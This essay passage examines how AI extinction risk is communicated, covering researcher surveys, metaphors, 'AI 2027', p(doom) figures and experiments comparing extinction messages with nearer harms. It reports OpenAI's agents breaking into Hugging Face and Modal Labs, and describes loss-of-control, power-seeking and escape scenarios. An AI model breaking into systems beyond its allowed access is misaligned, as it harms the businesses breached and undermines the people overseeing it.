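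A newer reply is that the warnings continued even as companies paused some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

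Pausing costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than a signature. But any company whose product had just broken into other businesses would have to stop and investigate, whatever its executives thought about extinction. The pause does contradict the idea that these companies will never slow down, but the public can't learn much from it about whether Altman believes what he signed in 2023.

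On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement between companies on how fast to go, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted, "Dario is right."

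The first proposal is the most useful for judging Amodei's sincerity, because it requires Anthropic to let outsiders in even if no other company does. The other two require nothing of Anthropic until its competitors or foreign governments agree, so an executive who wanted only to look responsible could also have made them. A sincere executive might still set those conditions, since a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

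The replies make it very unlikely that fear of extinction is just advertising, but they are much weaker evidence that the rules companies ask for are good ones. Someone could believe all of Coxon's resignation post and still suspect that a licensing system would mainly protect OpenAI. Sætra and Danaher recommend separating the size of a risk from the politics of talking about it. This is good advice here, because executives' motives don't affect whether people could control a superintelligence.

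### What AI researchers think when someone asks them all

A petition attracts people who agree with it, whereas a survey also reaches those who don't. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They put the question about extinction in three ways, each to a different group:

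| Question | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, so many of those who take extinction seriously are optimistic overall.

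These estimates are rough. The third question covers only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its answers should be lower than those to the first, but they are higher. Mentioning loss of control apparently made these outcomes seem more likely. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Forecasters who debated the risk at length have mostly given lower figures than AI specialists. The researchers answered in 2023, long before AI agents broke into any company's systems, and may think differently now.

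Even with these problems, the survey shows a layperson how worried researchers typically are, which a list of signatures can't. The best-known warnings come from people who are more worried than the typical researcher. Axios reports that Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and Musk at up to 20%, while Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The median researcher's 5% is lower than any of these, but much too high to support the claim that AI researchers regard the idea as nonsense.

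A smaller survey may help explain why they disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that 111 AI experts fell roughly into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual technical name for the idea in step 4 that power helps with almost any goal. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

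Perhaps learning the argument makes researchers worry, or perhaps only those already worried bother to read about it. Field's survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and some experts may know the idea without knowing its name. But if the first explanation is even partly right, a layperson who defers to the average AI researcher often relies on someone who hasn't followed the argument either.

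## Comparisons, slogans, stories and probabilities as short versions

People who trust a worried expert will rarely recite all six steps of the loss-of-control argument to a friend. They pass on a comparison, a slogan, the plot of a story or a percentage instead. Each of these leaves out most of the argument, and listeners fill the gaps with what they already believe. But a short version can be enough for people to support a policy. In the 1980s many Americans wanted controls on the gases that damage the ozone layer, though very few had studied atmospheric chemistry.

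### Why people could picture the ozone hole

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar compared ozone with climate change in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000). He argued that as specialists learn more, everyone else knows a smaller share of what there is to know. Most people therefore need a good reason to learn any particular piece of science, and an easy way to understand it. The ozone hole met both needs, but he thought climate change met neither. The ozone hole was a "hot crisis", a danger that felt immediate, concrete and relevant to everyday life. It could also be explained with "bridging metaphors", his term for easily understood images from popular culture.

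Public debate described the thinning ozone layer as a shield with a hole in it. *The New American*, a right-wing magazine, quotes Ungar explaining that people already knew about rays penetrating a damaged shield from *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. They could therefore guess that a hole in the ozone layer was dangerous. The rays caused skin cancer, which people could connect with going to the beach. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), an article sceptical of the danger, cites a poll in which 94% of Americans had heard about the thinning ozone layer.

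Climate campaigners also had many metaphors. Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* lists a frog in boiling water, loaded dice, angry beasts, bathtubs and bungee jumpers attached to rollercoasters, none of which had much influence. The greenhouse had more, but most people like greenhouses, so the comparison conveys little danger.

The picture of the ozone layer as a shield was so successful that people wrongly applied it to climate change. Skeptical Science's *75% of Americans want to see climate change taught in schools* reports a survey in which 73% of Americans thought the ozone hole contributed at least a little to climate change. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* describes the usual reasoning, in which pollution makes a hole, more sunshine gets in and the planet heats up. This is a reasonable deduction from the picture of a shield. *Heat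 Trapping Blanket Reframe Card* (2023), from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, suggests saying instead that burning coal and gas thickens a blanket of carbon dioxide around the Earth. This picture avoids the confusion because it doesn't involve a hole, and the card advises explaining a harmful effect of the extra heat immediately after using it.

Another explanation for the difference is that the ozone layer was much cheaper to fix. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares prominent estimates from the time of what each treaty would cost and bring the United States. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on ozone, would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, mainly by preventing skin cancer and cataracts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on climate, would cost it $325 billion and bring benefits worth $12 billion. American chemical companies were also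 making good progress on substitutes for the ozone-depleting gases by 1986, and the United States had banned those gases in aerosol sprays years before anyone found the ozone hole.

The Kyoto figure is low largely because the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, on one of the estimates Sunstein uses. It doesn't measure how much harm warming does. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion. This difference may explain both Kyoto's cost and the lack of a picture for climate change, since one family of gases is easier to replace and to depict than most of the energy supply.

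Sunstein himself thinks the vividness of the ozone hole mattered. The picture probably helped people to care, and the cheap remedy allowed governments to act. The cost of acting on AI looks more like that of climate change, because a ban on superintelligence would take away a product that some of the world's most valuable companies are trying to build. ControlAI's statement for lawmakers praises specialised AI as a kind of substitute, but investors may not accept it as one.

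### Comparisons with older dangers

As before, the steps are (1) training rather than programming, (2) unintended goals, (3) long-range planning, (4) power-seeking, (5) deployment anyway and (6) a mistake nobody can undo.

| Short version | Steps it keeps | Steps it loses | What a listener may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more intelligent species | 6, and part of 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | AI will have an animal's urge to dominate |
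| Nuclear weapons | The scale of 6, and the race in 5 | 1 to 4 | It does nothing until someone launches it |
| Pandemics | Part of 6 | 1 to 5 | It is a natural event, and the survivors will recover |
| Bridges and aircraft | Part of 5 | 1 to 4, and 6 | Engineers already know how to test for the danger |
| "Grown, not built" | 1 | 2 to 6 | AI is alive, or nobody is responsible for it |
| *The Terminator* | 5, and parts of 4 and 6 | 1 to 3 | AI must become conscious before it is dangerous |

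Comparing AI to a more intelligent species takes only a sentence, because everyone knows what humans have done to other animals. In his statement to the Senate, Bourgon adds that humans drove species to extinction without hostility, because human goals conflicted with what the animals needed. This counters the belief that AI would have to be evil to be dangerous. But a critic can answer that people and wolves fight over rank because they evolved in groups, and chatbots didn't. The reply is step 4, that a system can seek power simply because power helps it finish a job. The comparison doesn't include that reply, so the advocate still has to explain it.

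The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI ranks it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The ranking conveys how much attention the problem deserves, but not how extinction would happen. The comparisons mislead listeners who take them as explanations. Humanity has survived every pandemic so far, and a person who thinks of AI as the next one will probably ask about preparedness and vaccines.

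Comparisons with bridges and aircraft serve a more modest purpose. As García Martínez sets out the argument, AI is like other high-risk industries, which have to meet strict safety standards, so AI should too. People can agree with this without believing in superintelligence. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. García Martínez warns that the conversation can turn to bridges instead of AI, which wastes a lawmaker's limited time.

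The comparison also hides a disagreement about how long proof would take. Engineers prove a bridge safe by showing that it can carry several times the heaviest load they expect, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system would seek power in a new situation. A lawmaker who supports "prove it's safe first" may be picturing a few months of paperwork, while the advocate may be thinking of a ban lasting decades.

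### Slogans, and whether wording matters

"AI is grown, not built" comes from *The Compendium* (2024), an online introduction to AI risk by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and others. García Martínez recommends it because lawmakers have to defend their positions in their own words. If a constituent asks why an MP supports the campaign, the MP can't just say that the campaigners were likeable and persuasive.

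It's a good slogan because it deals with step 1, which listeners have to accept before the later steps make sense. But the word "grown" suggests a plant, which is alive and mostly harmless. It also understates how many decisions companies make, such as which data to use, which behaviour to reward and when to release the result. García Martínez pairs the slogan with the point that developers are building agents as well as tools, which covers step 3.

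Many critics think such language misleads people by making software sound like a living thing. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited 900 Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

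Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites like YouTube. For each technology, one group's version used human terms and the other's avoided them. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks.

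Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whether people thought humans might lose control of AI. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no difference between the human and the plain wording for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

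The Doomsday readers did come to think worse of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real shift, and had less confidence in safety testing, with a factor of 37. The result was inconclusive on whether they became more likely to believe that humans could lose control of AI. One set of questions on control was always asked before the reading and a different set after it, which makes a change harder to detect.

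These results suggest that campaigners and critics can worry a bit less about using humanlike verbs for AI, but they don't settle the matter. The humanlike wording appeared only in neutral articles, so the experiment didn't compare a warning that AI "wants to survive" with the same warning in plainer terms. A single session also can't show the effects of years of such language.

Technical vocabulary seems to matter more. *Jargon as a Barrier to Effective Science Communication* (Bullock et al., 2019) and *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman et al., 2020) report on about 650 adults who read short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. The passages had the same content, written either with many specialist terms or in ordinary words. People who read the jargon found it harder to process, even when they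 were offered definitions. They also felt less interested in science and less like the kind of person who understands it.

In Bullock and colleagues' analysis, readers who struggled with the text resisted its message more, saw the technology as riskier and supported it less. An explanation of AI risk that mentions "misaligned mesa-optimisers" might therefore make listeners more nervous about AI but less persuaded by the speaker. Definitions didn't help, so a glossary probably won't either. García Martínez advises dropping terms like "AGI" and "frontier systems" and describing what they refer to.

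### The Terminator and "AI 2027"

Most people already know a story about AI turning on its makers. In the *Terminator* films, the American military puts a computer called Skynet in charge of its weapons. Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. As a summary of the risk from AI, this is better than its reputation, because people deploy the system and it resists being shut down. But Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, so viewers learn to watch for consciousness. They also see gunfights between humans and metal skeletons, in a war that the humans eventually win.

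A lawmaker who says "like the Terminator" may have understood step 4 or may be joking. Campaigners have therefore tried to replace the film with stories that include the missing steps. The best known is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published online in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research, the systems improve quickly, and the United States and China race each other. It has two endings, one where people slow down and one where they don't. The writers said they were aiming for accuracy and wanted to be concrete because claims about the future are often too vague to check.

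It reached people who don't read technical papers. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview that May, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. A YouTube retelling drew millions of views. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the original a work of fiction.

*AI 2027* includes all six steps in some form, but it shows them happening instead of arguing that they would. Adding detail to a prediction tends to make it seem more likely. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second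 group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Readers of *AI 2027* may similarly find the scenario more convincing as details accumulate, even though each one makes that exact future less likely.

The date in the title caused a different problem, because most readers took it as a prediction. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the "modal" year for human-level AI, meaning the single most likely one, and that the writers' median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have, say, an 80% chance of being wrong.

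In late December 2025 the writers published a new forecast with later dates, and news outlets covered it in the new year. Antena 3 reported in its headline that the end is coming later. The Croatian site Bug, in *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, said that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. Bug also wrote in a subheading that AI destruction is no longer predicted, but the article itself says only that the new forecast doesn't estimate when or whether humanity dies. Readers were therefore told, a year before 2027 began, that the prediction had failed.

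Later assessments of the forecast got less attention. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July the authors raised this to about 75%, based on preliminary data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the authors' forecasts then became slightly shorter again. The group is grading its own work, but it publishes its misses. Its next scenario is titled *AI 2040: Plan A*, so people who remember only the titles will have trouble following the changes in its forecasts.

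If events move at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, that is a respectable result for a forecaster on a question this hard, but it can be disastrous for a campaigner, because opponents need only point out that the date in the title has passed. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) was a bestseller, and Vice reports that people think it helped to inspire China's one-child policy. It also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. That didn't happen, and half a century later critics still bring it up when environmentalists give warnings. A range of dates would have protected *AI 2027* better, but it would have made a worse title.

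### The book and the films

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. Its title makes a conditional claim, so unlike *AI 2027* it gives no date that could turn out to be wrong. The title also implies the book's policy, that nobody should build superintelligence. But it omits the book's condition that the superintelligence be built with anything like present methods and understanding. Someone who sees only the cover could reasonably think the writers oppose building superintelligence under all circumstances.

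The book covers the six steps in about 250 pages, using parables and a story about a fictional AI called Sable that escapes from its makers. It became a New York Times bestseller, and people outside the field endorsed it, including the actor Stephen Fry and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Reviewers disagreed sharply. Among the critical ones, Stephen Marche in the New York Times compared its digressions to being stuck in a room with annoying students on their first mushroom trip, and Adam Becker complained in The Atlantic that it made no scientific case for its claims.

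The more useful criticism came from people who share some of the worry. The philosopher William MacAskill, who knows the other steps of the argument, objected to step 6. He thought the book relied too heavily on a comparison with evolution and paid too little attention to the possibility that AI will improve gradually, giving developers time to learn from weaker systems.

The title's certainty makes "everyone dies" easy to remember and hard to water down, but it is also the title's main weakness as communication. A reader who finishes the book thinking there is a 20% chance of extinction has, strictly speaking, rejected its thesis and might tell friends that the book is wrong, even though a 20% chance would justify most of what Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do. Sales figures can't show how many readers came to that conclusion, and apart from a survey at a Harvard event about the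 book, there is little evidence of how the argument affected its audience.

Film can reach people who will never read 250 pages. García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people a better gut feeling for what is coming than any polished pitch. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached American cinemas in March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks worried researchers, enthusiasts and company heads what kind of world his child will live in. Viewers see that serious people disagree, which a slogan can't show, but they learn less about the mechanism because the film covers many opinions in a few minutes each. They may leave thinking that the question is about temperament and that one can choose to be an optimist.

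Studies of two climate films suggest that stories can affect viewers' attitudes, but that the wider effects can be small. After *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which the climate collapses within days, the researcher Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen it were more concerned about climate change than those who hadn't. But only about a tenth of adults had seen it, so national opinion hardly changed. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* left viewers better informed and more willing to act, but that a month later they had not necessarily done so.

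### What a 10% chance of doom means to a listener

The shortest version is a single number. AI researchers call their personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe "p(doom)", and for years they mostly exchanged these figures among themselves. The public discovered the habit in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger gave his own figure in support of Jacob Coxon's resignation post. A percentage looks like a measurement, but it leaves out all six steps and shows only how worried someone is.

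A short version usually leaves out the condition attached to a claim. Axios quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, saying he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better methods of alignment. The condition makes his statement much stronger or much weaker, depending on whether the listener thinks the methods will improve.

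Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that governments will impose strict controls on advanced AI. She puts the chance of extinction at 4% with the controls and 30% without them. Her overall estimate is:

(0.5 × 4%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 17%

If a journalist asks for her p(doom), she could honestly say 17%, or 30% if she takes the question to mean "if we carry on like this". A voter couldn't learn from either number that controls would lower the risk by 26 percentage points, which is probably what a voter most needs to know. If her warnings work and strict controls become 90% likely, her overall estimate falls to 6.6%. Newspapers would report that a leading pessimist had backed down, although she had only changed her mind about how likely controls were.

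The number also differs from the risks people are used to hearing about. Airlines run roughly 100,000 flights a day, so safety experts can count the crashes. If 10% of flights crashed, there would be 10,000 crashes a day. There are no past cases of superintelligence killing everyone to count, so two well-informed researchers can give 2% and 50% without either having made a mistake in arithmetic. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for extreme uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

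The researchers have a point that these are different kinds of probability, but I think the passengers have a better one. An engineer who says 10% because she has no idea whether the wings will hold is no more reassuring than one who tested ten planes and lost one. The aircraft comparison is more misleading about the alternative to flying. A passenger who gets off can take another flight, whereas a patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept a 10% chance of dying in surgery. People who expect AI to cure diseases think humanity is more like the patient, and people who think humanity can wait see it as more like the passenger.

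Replacing the number with words would probably make things worse. In 1961, military planners told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible later said he had meant about 30%. Kennedy apparently took the phrase as encouragement, and the invasion failed within three days. The imaginary researcher would do better to give two numbers, which takes about five seconds: 30% if governments do nothing and 4% if they impose strict controls.

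## Whether to lead with extinction or with nearer harms

People who want strict controls on advanced AI disagree about what a campaigner with time for only one sentence should say. Some would say that AI could kill everyone, because that is why they want the controls. Others would begin with jobs, children, fraud or electricity bills, because a listener can see in a step or two how AI might affect those. Many on both sides take the risk of extinction seriously, so they are mostly arguing about tactics and honesty.

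### The case for saying it plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for speaking plainly about extinction in its 2024 communications strategy. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It thinks lawmakers will pass laws that strong only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". Most bills end in compromise, and a lawmaker who supports a bill because of deepfakes will probably accept a compromise that deals only with deepfakes.

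MIRI gives three reasons for being blunt. Many groups already take the diplomatic route, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but water the message down in public. Audiences are also tired of political performance and know when someone is manipulating them. MIRI considers the third reason the most important, which is that a softened message can't justify asking the world to stop building AI. A listener who hears only that AI may put some people out of work will think that remedy is out of proportion. MIRI offers no data for any of this. It says it is probably making some mistakes, and it expects some people to dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term.

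ControlAI kept the word "extinction" in its statement for lawmakers despite warnings that nobody would sign it. García Martínez concludes from the campaign's success that early feedback often comes from a handful of people and shouldn't overturn a core message. She also advises, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," and warns against changing the message to suit a party, because colleagues compare notes.

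The signatures show that many politicians will sign a statement that mentions extinction. But nobody offered a similar group of lawmakers a statement about jobs, so the signatures don't show that mentioning extinction worked better than the alternatives. García Martínez thinks nearer harms also helped her, because sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt existing law and look into AI more deeply. Talking about extinction can also leave people unsure how to act. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up practical next steps much earlier.

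*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, offers some support for plain speaking, though it opposes both camps. It respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, while disagreeing deeply with them, but objects to organisations that survey the public for whatever messages will turn people against AI. Campaigners can reply that they worry about jobs as well as extinction, and that choosing which true thing to say first isn't lying. That reply works for a campaigner who would still want the policy for the nearer harm alone. But someone who talks about electricity bills, and would want the data centre stopped even if it ran on free power, is hiding their main reason.

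### The case for starting closer to home

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make the fullest argument for leading with nearer harms. They work at the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want governments to prevent it. But they think elected governments will stand up to the technology industry only under public pressure, and that three years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't created that pressure.

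In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but 60% worried about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should connect AI to things people already care about. They also found that hardly anyone searched Google for "AI regulation" after the 2023 statement on extinction or the first international AI safety summit. Searches rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They admit that search figures are volatile and a poor guide to lasting action.

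Other groups start with everyday harms because those harms are their main concern. In AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, campaigners call for people to care about AI as something that affects their material lives, instead of as "this abstract tech thing over there". Allies like these might object if they learned that someone was using job losses to introduce the topic of superintelligence.

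### Three psychological barriers and where the evidence comes from

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people might turn away from talk of extinction. They took all three from research on other subjects and say they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die become defensive, hold on to their existing worldview, and minimise or reject the information. The supporting research includes work on conversations between cancer patients and their families, and on advertising. On this theory, people notice a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then dismiss it.

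One experiment on AI gives some reason to doubt this. About 1,200 Americans read either frightening or hopeful messages about catastrophic risk from AI. The frightening messages increased perceived risk the most, and both kinds made people more likely to look for further information. The hopeful messages increased support for regulation more, while the frightening ones had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. People didn't avoid the subject right after reading, though they might still do so a week later.

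Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public. They explain the exception by noting that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be why the film felt real, but it still reminded people of death and doesn't seem to have put them off.

**Misjudging exponential growth.** Many experiments have found that people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, even when they are well educated and know about the bias. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every six months. After a year it can do four-hour tasks, a gain of three hours. A listener who expects the same gain every year will predict 16-hour tasks after five years, or two days' work. But five years is long enough for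 ten doublings, so the system would be able to do 1,024-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work.

The listener's straight-line guess is wrong only if the doubling continues. If progress stalled after two years, the system would stay at 16 hours and the guess would be right. So someone who rejects a scenario like *AI 2027* may understand exponential growth but doubt that it will continue in this case. The bias also affects people's estimates of when AI might become dangerous more than their estimates of whether it could. It should make them underestimate the threat to their jobs too, so it gives little reason to prefer one message over the other.

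**No link to one's own life.** People remember information better when they connect it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot, whereas nobody has experienced a superintelligence taking over. This seems the most plausible of the three barriers, but the original finding concerns memory. Trippenbach and colleagues extend it to whether people engage with a message and act on it, though people can remember a message well without acting on it.

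### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is older than the 2023 warnings. In 2022, before ChatGPT, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. The following year the editors of *Nature* told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. The House of Lords took a milder view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and shouldn't distract policymakers, but that a catastrophe couldn't be ruled out.

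Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge of distraction on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

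Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with its opening text. One group read about AI threatening humanity, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how big its impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. The adjusted p-values account for the large number of tests, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

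| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
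| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If reading about extinction had distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the rating of impact in May fell, and the change narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with a larger sample, they did not find the fall again. Every group in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

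The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction stops people worrying about bias or job losses. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" But the participants read five headlines once and could give every problem a high rating, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund, regulate and put on their agendas.

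That version of the charge is harder to prove. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into two steps. Talk of extinction has to have certain effects, such as more investment in AI or a bigger role for technology executives, and those effects have to draw attention away from present harms. The paper gives a simpler explanation for the investment, that ChatGPT made people want to invest, which then made others worry. Someone could test the charge by counting the hours legislatures spent on discrimination by AI before and after 2023, and comparing countries where extinction was in the news with those where it wasn't.

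The experiments also can't settle the argument between campaigners. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. A message can leave people's other worries intact without persuading them to act.

### Tests of one message against another

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last.

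This method ranks messages well, but one has to come last even if all of them work. The results also depend heavily on how each message is worded. The mental health theme scored badly mostly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Three messages are too few to judge extinction as a subject. Young adults were also less put off by extinction than others were, and ranked it fourth of the six themes. And respondents read a short message with none of the argument behind it, so the results show how extinction does as a slogan. The jobs theme had a weakness too, because people in focus groups cared a lot about jobs but saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected it with politics.

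A larger British trial, reported in a technology founder's blog post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, had a similar result. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled its index to the highest score. If so, 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

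The post isn't fully reliable. It says public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60%. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) also reports that Social Change Lab found people were most concerned about AI in warfare, not the environment. Both could be true, because villagers can stop a data centre but probably not a drone programme, so people may do more about environmental harm even if AI in warfare worries them more.

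The post supports its case by comparing two campaigns. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing is much easier than marching, and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence had almost 65,000 signatures.

The newest test combines the two approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which American conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script moved from present harms to catastrophe, using warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, the researchers replaced the executives'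 warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most respondents hadn't heard it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer sounded far-fetched to them.

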